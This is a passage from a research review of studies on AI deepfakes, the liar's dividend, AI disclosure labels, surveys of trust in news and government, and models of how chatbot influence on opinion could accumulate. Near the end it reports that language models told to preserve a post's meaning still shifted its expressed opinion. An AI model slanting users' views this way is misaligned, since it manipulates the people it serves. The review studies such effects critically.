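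The model fits the results, but the experiment did not test every alternative explanation. Enjoying a quiz cannot explain the extra visits, because the comparison group took one too. However, the newspaper ran the quiz, so readers may have concluded that its journalists know about AI fakes. The same quiz from another organization might not have increased visits to Süddeutsche Zeitung. Also, 94 percent of the participants already subscribed, so the result may not apply to people who have no news source they trust.

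An experiment by Dobber and colleagues suggests that warning people about AI disinformation may not make them value journalism more. In June 2023, 658 Dutch adults read a news article about generative AI or, for comparison, one about older workers. Those who read either of two AI articles stressing the danger of disinformation trusted journalism about 0.3 to 0.4 SD less than the comparison group, and were no more willing to follow or pay for journalistic news. The researchers had expected these two articles to make readers value journalism more. Neutral and reassuring articles about AI did not lower trust.

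In both experiments, warnings about AI lowered stated trust, including trust in sources that could help. The results on demand for news differ, perhaps because Dobber and colleagues asked about intentions and about journalism in general, while Campante and colleagues recorded visits to a newspaper that the participants had already chosen.

### A bridge that never collapsed

A deepfake is an image, recording or video that AI has created or altered to show something that did not happen. Most research on political deepfakes concerns fake statements by politicians. In *False failures, real distrust* (2025), Ahmed, Masood and colleagues instead tested whether a fake disaster could reduce trust in government. In June 2023, they showed some participants an AI-generated image of a collapsed bridge, presented as a social media post. Americans saw a bridge in Detroit, and Singaporeans saw one in western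 Singapore. All participants then rated the statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing" from 1 to 5.

| Country | People | Distrust without the image | Distrust after the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 303 | 3.19 | 3.48 |
| Singapore | 310 | 2.51 | 2.46 |

The American increase equals 0.24 standard deviations and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The study detected no change in Singapore. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this is because Singaporeans trust their government more to begin with and serious infrastructure failures are rare there. They also suggest that the country is so small that some participants may have known the bridge was standing.

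These explanations may be right, but the evidence that the countries differ is weaker than it looks. The effect was significant in one country and not in the other, but that does not prove that the two effects differ. In a rough calculation from the published averages, the difference between them falls just short of statistical significance. The images also differed between the countries, so one may have been more convincing.

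The comparison group saw no image, so it is unclear what caused the American result. A genuine photograph of a collapsed bridge, or a question about the state of the roads, might have raised distrust just as much. The researchers also did not check whether participants believed the image. Among Americans who saw it, those with more education expressed less distrust, while education made little difference in the comparison group. Higher scores on a short reasoning test did not have a similar protective effect.

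### After people learn they were fooled

In the bridge experiment, distrust came from a fake that people may have taken for real. Discovering the deception can also do damage. In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2025) presented 951 Germans with either a deepfake or authentic media, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video, and then told them which it was.

People who learned that they had seen or heard a deepfake found media less credible afterwards, whatever the format, but people who learned that theirs was authentic did not. Even people who had been shown nothing fake became less confident that they could tell real from fake. Perhaps just raising the question made them realize how little evidence they had for judging.

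Lower confidence is not necessarily harmful. Readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung did little better than chance at spotting AI images, so anyone who felt sure they could was probably mistaken. Lower confidence becomes harmful if it leads people to dismiss real evidence, which politicians can encourage.

### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the benefit a public figure gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term, arguing that deepfakes would make such denials easier to believe. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022.

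Participants either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some then saw a false statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story misleading or the video a deepfake. One version suggested that nobody can be sure what is real anymore. The other blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally. In most of the experiments, the comparison group saw no response from the politician.

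The table shows how much each claim raised support for the politician, in standard deviations.

| False claim | Written report, four experiments | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can be sure what is real | 0.17 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Opponents are behind it | 0.21 | Not significant | 0.14 |

Both claims helped the politician when the scandal was reported in writing. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw either claim. The claims persuaded members of the politician's own party, independents and even some members of the opposing party.

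Only one of four tests found that politicians benefited from denying a video. People may find video harder to dismiss than text. The denials also differed, because a politician who calls a video a deepfake is alleging that someone went to the trouble of making one, while one who disputes a written story only has to say that it is wrong.

Another experiment casts doubt on how much of the dividend is due to AI or fake news. It compared the claim about uncertainty with a plain denial and with an apology. The claim did better than the apology by 0.10 SD but was not significantly better than the plain denial, so politicians may gain about as much from a plain denial as from invoking misinformation. Widespread talk of fakes may have made plain denials more believable too, but the experiment could not test that.

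It is also unclear whether people believed the claims. When Schiff and colleagues asked directly whether the politician had made the remark, 44 percent of the comparison group said yes, compared with about 35 percent of those who saw a false claim. Earlier experiments with a vaguer question found no significant change in belief. Some people may have supported the politician for fighting back without believing the claim.

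The false claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was lower after a false claim (by 0.12 SD) and after a plain denial than after an apology, most likely because an apology raises trust by confirming that the journalists were right. In one experiment, a fact-check after the claim removed the politician's gain, although the gain in that experiment was small.

### Denying a video in 2024

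All of these experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, and audiences may since have become more likely to doubt what they see. A meta-analysis of 24 publications, described in the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, found more skepticism toward false images and video in newer studies, but also more belief in AI-written text.

*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) tested whether falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake helps a politician. In early 2024, 182 Germans, mostly students, watched a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, and saw an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher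 on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think the video was fake.

This result does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding on video, because it compares the deepfake claim with an apology, and there was no group in which the politician said nothing. Apologizing meant admitting to being drunk at work, which may have lowered the ratings without the deepfake claim raising them. Consistent with this, the researchers found that only about a sixth of the 1.2-point difference was associated with a stronger belief that the video was fake. The participants also knew little about the politicians, while voters judging their own representative would have other information to consider.

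There was no detectable effect on trust in the media, as in the earlier experiments that compared false claims with silence. People who thought the video was fake trusted the media less, but they may have distrusted it beforehand.

### Telling readers about AI

Many people want news organizations to disclose their use of AI, but disclosure can reduce their trust in a story. According to WYSO's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026), 94 percent of people in a 2024 survey by Trusting News, a US project that advises journalists, wanted newsrooms to disclose it. In the project's next study, 42 percent said that seeing such a disclosure made them less likely to trust the story. Editor & Publisher's *Most readers want publishers to label AI generated articles* describes the same conflict in an experiment by Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon.

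Wang and Huang's *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* combined 30 experiments and found that, on average, people considered news slightly less credible when they thought a machine had written it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) is one of the most representative tests, with a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Participants read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it.

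The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in the policy but did not change their support for it, consistent with other evidence that labels do not make messages less persuasive. It did not make people more worried about misinformation in general. The label had a smaller effect on people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, the opposite of what the researchers expected. If familiarity with AI reduces the label's effect on perceived accuracy, that effect may shrink as AI becomes common in journalism.

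So far, the evidence suggests that AI labels don't make people doubt false content more than true content, which they would need to do to improve discernment. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* describes experiments with nearly 2,000 people in which the label reduced belief in true and false headlines alike, even when a person had written them. *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026) describes a study of science posts on social media in which labels made true information seem less credible and false information seem more credible.

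One reason for the penalty is that people take "AI-generated" to mean that no human was involved, but a fuller explanation may not help. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared a single line about AI use with a paragraph that described what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. The paragraph lowered trust and made people less willing to subscribe, while the single line did not. Yet about two thirds of participants preferred the detailed version. With only 40 participants, the study could easily have missed an effect of the single line.

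Both disclosures made readers more likely to check an article's source. The researchers had chosen source-checking as a sign of low trust, but interviewees said they checked mainly because the topic interested them. A discerning reader would also check sources, so a disclosure that lowers trust ratings and prompts more checking may do some good.

### When readers guess wrong

Readers also penalize news outlets that they wrongly believe have used AI. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,870 British adults read an article from The Conversation with either the original news photograph or a close AI imitation. Some saw a label giving the image's source. Participants could then sign up for the outlet's newsletter.

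Neither the image nor the label made much difference to the sign-up rate, which was between 36.5 and 39.3 percent in every group. Of the people who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47 percent thought it was AI-generated, and adding the photographer's credit only reduced this to 43 percent. But people who believed they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, whether or not they were right.

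Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the image drive demand, but their experiment does not establish this because they randomly assigned the images, not the beliefs. They also asked about the image after people had decided about the newsletter. Someone who already disliked the outlet might have been more likely to suspect it of using AI.

Even so, the confusion limits what labels can achieve. An outlet that never uses AI images cannot rely on a photo credit to prove it, and one that does use AI has a reason not to say so. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in whoever disclosed it, even when disclosure was mandatory. Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* advises newsrooms to disclose despite the loss of trust, and to stress accuracy and ethics when they do.

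### Trust over months

Nearly all of these experiments measured trust by asking people about it within minutes. Such answers may not last, and they can differ from behavior, as they did among the German newspaper's readers. The subscription records from that experiment are the best long-term evidence, but they measure loyalty to one newspaper rather than trust in news. In February 2026, the team surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found that the AI quiz had no detectable effect on concern or trust. Almost everyone in that survey gave Süddeutsche Zeitung the highest possible rating, so the survey could hardly have detected an increase in trust in the paper.

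Surveys can cover longer periods than experiments, but they cannot easily separate cause from effect. *Effects of AI Disinformation Content Exposure on Political Cynicism* (Bruns, 2026) describes a survey of about 1,200 Americans before the 2024 election. People who reported seeing more AI-generated disinformation thought it was more widespread, and people who thought it was more widespread were more cynical about politics. Seeing fakes may have made them cynical, or cynical people may be quicker to decide that something is fake.

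The experiments also concern AI as a source of fakes or a tool for journalists, and none measured trust in news organizations or government after people had used a chatbot regularly. Someone who asks a chatbot about the news every day might come to rely less on journalists, or might trust them more after seeing their reports confirmed, and these experiments cannot show which is more likely.

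## Surveys of trust in news, AI answers and government

Surveys that repeat the same questions every year can track trust for much longer than the experiments did, and in many more countries. The largest on news is the YouGov survey for the *Digital News Report 2026* from the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research center at the University of Oxford. It covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, most of them countries.

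Trust in news was 37 percent, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015. Over the past year, the share of people who get news from chatbots each week rose from 7 to 10 percent. The survey cannot show whether either change caused the other.

### What the headline figures count

The report's figures on chatbots have different bases, which the table sets out.

| Result | Percent | Share of whom |
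|---|---|---|
| Think most news can be trusted most of the time | 37 | All respondents |
| Used a chatbot for news in the past week | 10 | All respondents |
| Call AI their main source of news | 1 | All respondents |
| Trust the news they get from chatbots | 44 | People who use chatbots for news |
| Always or often click through from a chatbot to a news source | 4 | All respondents in 27 markets |

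Coverage of the report has sometimes mixed these bases. Most of the respondents on whom the 4 percent figure is based don't use chatbots for news, so they have no chatbot links to click. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 44 percent and the 4 percent in one sentence, which makes it sound as if only 4 in 100 chatbot users regularly look at the original article.

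As a rough estimate, about 40 percent of people who use chatbots for news each week in those 27 markets often click through. This assumes that a tenth of people there are weekly users and that everyone who often clicks through is among them. The real share is probably lower, because some people who often click through may use chatbots for news less than once a week. In the Reuters Institute podcast *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), the report's co-author Amy Ross Arguedas adds that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds more responsible.

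The same problem affects the comparison with other platforms. Nineteen percent of respondents said they often click through to news sources from search engines, and 17 percent said the same of social media. Arguedas attributes much of the difference from chatbots to far more people using search and social media. The figures therefore reflect where publishers' readers come from more than how chatbot users behave.

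The 44 percent figure comes from people who have chosen to get news from a chatbot and the 37 percent figure from everyone, so the two don't show that people trust chatbots more than the press. When the institute asked everyone about news from chatbots, trust was low.

The survey asked about chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, not the AI summaries above search results, which many more people see. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, 60 percent said they read AI summaries in search results, while 13 percent said they used chatbots to get news (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

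### Who gets news from chatbots

Use of chatbots for news is highest in the youngest age group, though it grew more among people aged 25 to 44. It is also more common among people already interested in news. Arguedas thinks interest matters because a person has to open a chatbot and type a question. People on the far left and far right use chatbots for news more than people in the center do, which Arguedas also attributes to their greater interest.

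The use of chatbots for news varies widely between countries. In South Korea, 14 percent of people had used one for news in the past week, compared with 4 percent in the UK, the lowest figure in the survey. Use grew most in parts of Asia and only weakly in northern and western Europe and the United States. It grew mostly in places where many people already got news from social media and video platforms.

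About four in ten users said they asked chatbots follow-up questions about the news. This was the most common use in 33 of the 45 markets where the institute asked about this. Around a third asked for the latest news, and similar shares wanted a summary, a simpler version, or help judging whether a source was reliable. The most common use was getting summaries in the UK and Canada, and getting the latest news in Taiwan and South Korea.

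More people tend to use chatbots for news in countries where trust in chatbots is higher. Arguedas seems to mean trust in the news that chatbots provide, rather than trust in news generally, because the podcast compares this link with weaker ones for search and social media. People may use chatbots because they trust them, or come to trust them through use. The link also may not hold for individuals, since the people in a country who trust chatbots might not be the ones using them for news.

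### Who takes the blame for an AI error

A chatbot can misreport a news story that was accurate. Alongside its audit of AI answers with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the BBC surveyed 2,000 people in the UK about how such errors affect trust.

According to Press Gazette, a British trade publication, 36 percent said AI companies should ensure the answers are accurate, and 31 percent gave a role to government or regulators. But 23 percent said news providers should be responsible for content that carries their name, even when AI introduced the error. Asked more directly, 35 percent agreed the news source should be held responsible. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that people of all ages blamed the source at least in part.

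According to the EBU and BBC report on the audit, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. Suppose a newspaper correctly reports that a hospital will close in June, and a chatbot cites the article but gives the date as January. A reader who goes there in February and finds the hospital open may blame the newspaper, which has nothing to correct and may never find out about the chatbot's answer.

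An error in an AI summary of a newspaper's reporting can damage the newspaper's reputation only if the reader notices it. Just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately, so many may not check. If they miss the error, the newspaper keeps its reputation for the moment, but they are left with a false belief that seems to have come from the newspaper.

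The 42 percent figure is based on people's predictions about themselves. Only 4 percent of people in the UK had used a chatbot for news in the past week, so many were probably imagining a situation they had never been in, though some had read AI summaries elsewhere. Such predictions can be wrong. In the experiment with Süddeutsche Zeitung, readers' stated trust fell slightly while their visits to the newspaper's site rose. The BBC also has an interest in the result, as it did in the audit. An experiment could test the claim by giving people either an accurate or an inaccurate AI answer that cites the same article, telling them which it was, and measuring their trust in the outlet.

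If the prediction is even partly right, an outlet's reputation depends somewhat on how well other companies' software summarizes its work, and careful reporting would protect that reputation less than before. Well-known outlets could be most at risk if chatbots cite them most often, although loyal readers may be slower to blame them.

### Trust in government

Americans' trust in their government fell long before chatbots were widely used. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) compiles surveys going back to 1958, when 73 percent of Americans said they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. The figure reached 77 percent in 1964, then dropped during the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal to about a quarter by 1980. It recovered twice, in the mid-1980s and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but has not been above 30 percent since 2007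 and was 17 percent in September 2025.

The table shows the percentages starting with the last of these surveys before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Each party's figures include independents who lean toward it.

| Survey | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 20 | 29 | 9 |
| June 2023 | 16 | 25 | 8 |
| May 2024 | 22 | 35 | 11 |
| February 2025 | 17 | 15 | 20 |
| September 2025 | 17 | 9 | 26 |

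Overall trust in government changed little in those years, but Republicans became more trusting than Democrats when Donald Trump returned to office. Democrats' trust fell by 26 percentage points between May 2024 and September 2025, while Republicans' rose by 15. Since the 1970s, members of the president's party have consistently trusted the government more than members of the other party. Any effect of AI would have to be large to be noticeable among swings of this size.

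In later polls, Republicans still trusted the federal government more than Democrats did, and some measures of trust reached new lows. In a May 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2026), 33 percent of Republicans and 18 percent of Democrats trusted the federal government at least a majority of the time. These figures are higher than Pew's, but the question and sample differed, so they don't show a recovery. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in the government's handling of domestic and international problems had reached record lows in Gallup's surveys by October, as had trust in each of its three branches.

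The decline extends beyond government. Americans' average confidence in national institutions was below 30 percent for the fifth year in a row (Saad, *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*, 2026). That run began with Gallup's 2022 survey, some months before ChatGPT's release. Americans have also come to trust each other less in recent decades (Pew Research Center, *The American People Are in a Sour Mood*, 2026).

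Confidence in elections has been tracked for less time, but the timing of its decline fits an AI effect better. In July, the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,554 adults and found that 55 percent were confident the midterms would be run fairly and accurately. The figure had been 59 percent before the 2020 election, 64 percent in 2022 and 61 percent in 2024. Both declines since 2022 came after chatbots became popular. But confidence also rose by five points between 2020 and 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, so changes of this size can also have other causes.

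### What people expect from AI

Most surveys about AI's influence on public life record what people expect or want, so they measure worry rather than harm. In the February Pew survey, 40 percent of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and far fewer expected a positive one. About three in ten expected equally good and bad effects. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic than older people, even though they use chatbots more.

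People were more positive about their own experience. About three in ten said chatbots helped keep them informed, and only 5 percent said chatbots made them less informed. Both opinions could be accurate, since a tool can help its users and still harm the public, for example by making fakes easy to produce.

Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, based on an online survey of 2,000 people, found that half of UK adults expected AI to make online disinformation worse. Forty-three percent said they would be more likely to trust the use of AI in news if someone checked the output. Sixty-three percent looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI in the media, about twice the share who gave them a role when the BBC asked about errors, so the answer evidently depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

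Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,000 people. About 74 percent wanted campaigns always to disclose when AI had generated their messages, and more people would penalize a candidate for using AI than would not mind or would approve. A campaign that discloses its use of AI may therefore lose support, much as newsrooms seem to lose trust when they disclose theirs.

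In the Pew survey, 67 percent of Americans also had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Among Republicans the share fell from 70 to 61 percent, while among Democrats it rose from 54 to 74 percent. General trust in government follows the same pattern, so people seem to be judging whoever is in office at least as much as the government's record on AI. Gottfried and colleagues note that Democrats have also become more doubtful than Republicans that AI companies will act responsibly (65 against 53 percent), although the parties hardly differed two years earlier.

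### Why these surveys cannot show that AI lowered trust

Chatbots became popular while trust was low or falling, but much else changed in the same period. The *Digital News Report* found that social media and video networks had overtaken both television and news organizations' own sites and apps as the most widely used way of getting news. Interest in news was falling in many countries. Chatbot use has grown mostly where people already rely on social media for news, so the effects of chatbots and social media on trust would be hard to separate even by comparing countries.

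Chatbot users and non-users within a country differ in their interest in news, so a difference in their trust may not be an effect of chatbots. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on anyone's trust, and that 200 people in a group of 1,000 follow the news closely. Half of those 200 trust the news, as do 30 percent of the other 800. If the people who follow the news closely are more likely to use chatbots, a larger share of users than of non-users will trust the news.

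| Group | People who use chatbots for news | Share who trust news |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people who follow news closely | 60 | 50% |
| 800 other people | 40 | 30% |

Of the 100 chatbot users, 30 + 12 = 42 trust the news, or 42 percent. Of the 900 non-users, 70 + 228 = 298 do, or 33 percent. Chatbots appear to raise trust by nine points, although in this example they have no effect on it. Even if chatbots lowered trust by five points among users at each level of interest, 37 percent of users would trust the news, still more than the share of non-users. Researchers can compare people with the same level of interest, but they can adjust only for differences they have measured.

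Distrust of the news may also lead people to use chatbots. In Hong Kong and Turkey, judging news sources ranked higher among the uses of chatbots than it did elsewhere. Arguedas notes that such places tend to have less press freedom or lower trust in news. A person who suspects that newspapers are repeating the government's line has a good reason to ask a chatbot for a second opinion. If many users are like this, users will trust the news less than non-users do, even if chatbots have not changed their minds. This bias is in the opposite direction to the one in the example, so a simple comparison of users and non-users could be wrong in either direction.

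Only about a tenth of people use a chatbot for news every week, which also limits how much of a national decline in trust chatbots could explain directly. If weekly use lowered the share of users who trust the news by 10 points, the share in the whole population would fall by only 1 point. AI could still lower trust among people who never use it, through fakes they see on social media or warnings about those fakes. A survey that compares users with non-users would miss that effect, because both groups are exposed.

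A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, would provide better evidence. Researchers could measure people's trust before any of them used chatbots for news, then compare how it changed among those who started and those who did not. None of the surveys described here does this. Pew draws its respondents from a standing group, the American Trends Panel, but its published figures compare the public as a whole at different dates, so they don't show whether the people who took up chatbots are the ones whose trust changed. Even a panel study could mislead if people turn to chatbots around the time they lose trust in their usual newspaper. Frequent surveys would help establish which came first, though an event such as a scandal at the newspaper could still cause both.

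## Models of how small effects could add up across a population

An experiment that gives half its participants a slanted chatbot measures the difference between the two halves, so it misses anything that affects both equally. It also treats participants as independent of one another, although people influence each other's opinions.

Small effects could add up because many people share the same source. If a thousand people ask the same chatbot about a housing bill, its slant pushes them all the same way, whereas the biases of a thousand different friends would partly cancel out. People also talk to each other, so someone who never uses a chatbot can pick up its slant from a colleague who does. Chatbots and feed algorithms are also trained on what people write and click on, so opinions today can affect answers and rankings later.

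Researchers use mathematical models to work out how small effects could add up across a population. The models show what follows from their assumptions, but testing those assumptions requires other evidence.

### A simple model of drift

Suppose a population's average support for a policy is *m*, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each week, a chatbot pulls *m* toward its own position, *s*. Everything else in people's lives, such as news, friends and party loyalty, pulls it back toward a baseline, *b*. Each pull is proportional to the distance left to go:

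**weekly change in m = λ(s − m) + δ(b − m)**

Here λ is the strength of the chatbot's push and δ is the rate at which its effect fades. Opinion stops moving when the two pulls balance, at:

**(λs + δb) ÷ (λ + δ)**

The numbers in the table are illustrative. The baseline is 50 and the chatbot's position is 70, so a push of 0.01 moves opinion by 0.2 points in the first week.

| Push (λ) | Fading (δ) | Shift after eight weeks | Where opinion settles |
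|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.3 points | 53.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.5 points | 60.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.5 points | 55.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 1.4 points | 55.7 |

Halving the rate of fading in the first row leads to the same final opinion as doubling the weekly push. But a change in fading is much harder to detect in a short experiment. After eight weeks, the first two rows differ by only about 0.2 points, although opinion in the second row eventually settles almost 7 points further from the baseline.

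This affects how to read the shift of 0.034 standard deviations that Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of hidden arguments. In their side experiment on social media, the effect faded by about 16 percent a week over the first three weeks. If the effect of the hidden arguments faded at that rate, eight weeks would have produced most of the eventual effect of about 0.04 standard deviations. If it faded by only 1 percent a week, as in the second row, the same result would imply an eventual effect of about 0.23. Both figures are rough, because the assistant delivered many of its arguments in the last three weeks and the true effect could be zero.

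The weekly surveys are too imprecise to show which figure is closer to the truth. Each weekly estimate had a standard error of about 0.02 standard deviations, so a gradual rise to 0.034 would have been very hard to detect.

The model's simplifications could also make it overestimate or underestimate the effect. It assumes that a chatbot can keep persuading people indefinitely, but they may stop responding to an argument they have already heard. It also assumes that effects fade at a constant rate. In practice, part of an effect often disappears within weeks and the rest lasts longer, and people who follow new accounts on a platform may keep seeing their posts. The baseline may also move from 50, because it depends partly on other people's opinions.

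### When friends' opinions move too

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) model what happens when an AI edits the posts people write to each other. They first had nine language models draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinion expressed, for example toward gun control and against atheism.

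In the team's mathematical model, people repeatedly update their opinions by combining their original opinion with what their contacts' AI-edited posts seem to say. Suppose the average opinion starts at 50 and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way toward 70, so that one round of editing shifts the posts by an average of 2 points. If people give their original opinion a weight of 30 percent and their contacts' posts the rest, the average opinion eventually shifts by 3.8 points. If the weight on their original opinion is only 10 percent, it shifts by 9.5 points.

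Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the edits they had measured from one of the models, Google's Gemma. When 60 percent of users in the simulations had the AI edit their posts on abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the bias from a single round of editing.

The researchers measured the bias in the edits but assumed how much weight people give to their contacts, and the size of the shift depends heavily on that assumption. The simulated users also ran every post through the same AI. Few people do that now, and LinkedIn has discontinued the post-improvement feature that the researchers used as an example. The model does show why an experiment on separate individuals could miss most of an effect, because it would measure the 2 points but none of the later rounds.

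### Rankings that learn from clicks

Feed algorithms create another kind of feedback, because each person's clicks help determine what others see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models this process with three assumptions about news readers: they click more on items near the top of a list, they prefer articles from their own side, and those with extreme views like and share articles more often than others.

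The platform in the model has two settings. One gives an article extra credit when someone likes or shares it. The other, personalization, reduces the influence of clicks from people with different politics. With full personalization, clicks by people on the left don't affect the list that people on the right see.

The researchers checked their assumptions in an experiment with 432 Americans, who chose from lists of ten articles about the same event, shown in random order. All else being equal, people were about 9 percent more likely to click on an article than on the one just below it. Participants on the far left liked or shared about 50 percent of the articles they opened and those on the far right about 47 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent for everyone else.

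In a second experiment, 1,534 people used lists of articles whose order changed as earlier participants clicked. Some lists counted only clicks and were the same for everyone. Others were fully personalized and counted a like or share as 100 extra clicks. With the personalized lists, people on the left and right clicked about 20 percent more on extreme articles from their own side, and centrist news lost 15 to 20 percent of its clicks. The average position of centrist articles fell from 2.4 on the shared list to 3.9 on the left's list and 5.5 on the right's. People in the center did not change their reading significantly.

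The second experiment changed both settings at once, so only the simulations separate their effects. In the simulations, personalization did more than the reward for likes to divide what the left and right read. The experiment also had only three independent lists for each topic and version, too few for a statistical test that treats each list as one observation. The reported significance therefore depends on treating clicks, or small groups of clicks, as separate observations.

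D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people read but not what they thought afterwards, and the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram suggest that what people read can change without changing their opinions. Reading more extreme material might still affect their opinions over a longer period, but their experiment cannot show that.

### Chatbots that learn from their users

Companies train chatbots partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this could trap a population in a false belief. In their model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity:

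1. Each person makes their own noisy observations.
2. The AI learns from everyone's current beliefs and reports a combined estimate.
3. People treat this estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs.
4. The AI learns from the updated beliefs, and the double counting continues.

In a group of one AI and N − 1 people, the outcome depends on how much the AI trusts each person (λ₁) and how much each person trusts the AI (λ₂), where 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. If (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1, confidence grows faster than the evidence, and the group settles on a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens if λ₁ and λ₂ are both even slightly above 0.1.

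The threshold may be higher than it looks, even for a chatbot with millions of users, because, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, an AI that learns from more people may give each of them less weight. If it gives 100 people a weight of 0.01 each, the formula reduces to λ₂, and the group gets stuck only if people trust the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out conversations between people, and fact-checking and other sources the AI could learn from.

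The team then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano. These agents repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, the agents' opinions started out varied but ended up close together near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) cites a benchmark based on real group discussions, in which language models playing human roles converged too much. According to the same paper, a simulated population may also move toward one side just because the underlying model already leans that way.

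Qiu and colleagues also looked for the feedback in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. After each of three model updates, variety began to decline faster than it had before. But over the whole period it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed the most active individuals, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

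They call this early evidence. Another reason for caution is that the concepts in a message show what people ask about, which can become less varied without their opinions becoming more alike. An update might also lead people to use the AI for different things.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, reach a less one-sided conclusion. In their model, each person starts with one piece of information and repeatedly averages their beliefs with those of their contacts and an AI trained on everyone's beliefs. They ask whether the group ends up closer to the average of all the original information, which is the best estimate available.

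If the AI retrains quickly, it mostly repeats what the population already believes and preserves the excess influence of the largest group. In that case, no way of weighting the training data reliably improves learning across different social networks. If the AI retrains slowly enough, some weightings do. Separate AI systems for particular communities or topics also improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

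This model can't show that AI makes opinions more alike, because people in it reach a consensus even without AI. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) describes models that make different assumptions about how people respond to each other. In some, people listen only to those who already hold similar views, which can produce separate clusters. In others, people move further from views they oppose, which can produce two hostile camps. Whether a model predicts consensus or division may therefore depend largely on which assumption the researchers chose.

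### Cheaper persuasion for political leaders

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) considers what political leaders would do if AI made it cheap to change public opinion. In the model, a leader needs majority support to carry out a policy but may later want the opposite policy. Changing many people's minds at once costs disproportionately more than changing a few.

Suppose the cost of shifting public opinion is the square of the change in support, in percentage points. Lowering support for a policy from 80 percent to 50 percent then costs 30² = 900 units, while lowering it from 55 percent to 50 percent costs 5² = 25. A leader who expects to change policy therefore benefits from a public that is almost evenly divided, and cheaper persuasion makes it worthwhile to move opinion to that point sooner.

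Competition can move opinion away from an even split. When two opposed leaders alternate in power, one may prefer a large majority that the other cannot afford to overturn. But if persuasion becomes cheap enough, either leader can overturn any majority, and opinion moves back toward an even split.

Polarization here means only that opinion is close to evenly divided. A country where half the people mildly favor a policy and half mildly oppose it would count as fully polarized, even if nobody disliked the other side. The model also assumes that leaders can move opinion as far as they are willing to pay for. AI has made arguments cheaper to write but has done less to help get people's attention, so the total cost of persuasion may have fallen much less than the cost of writing.

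### Convergence, polarization or cancellation

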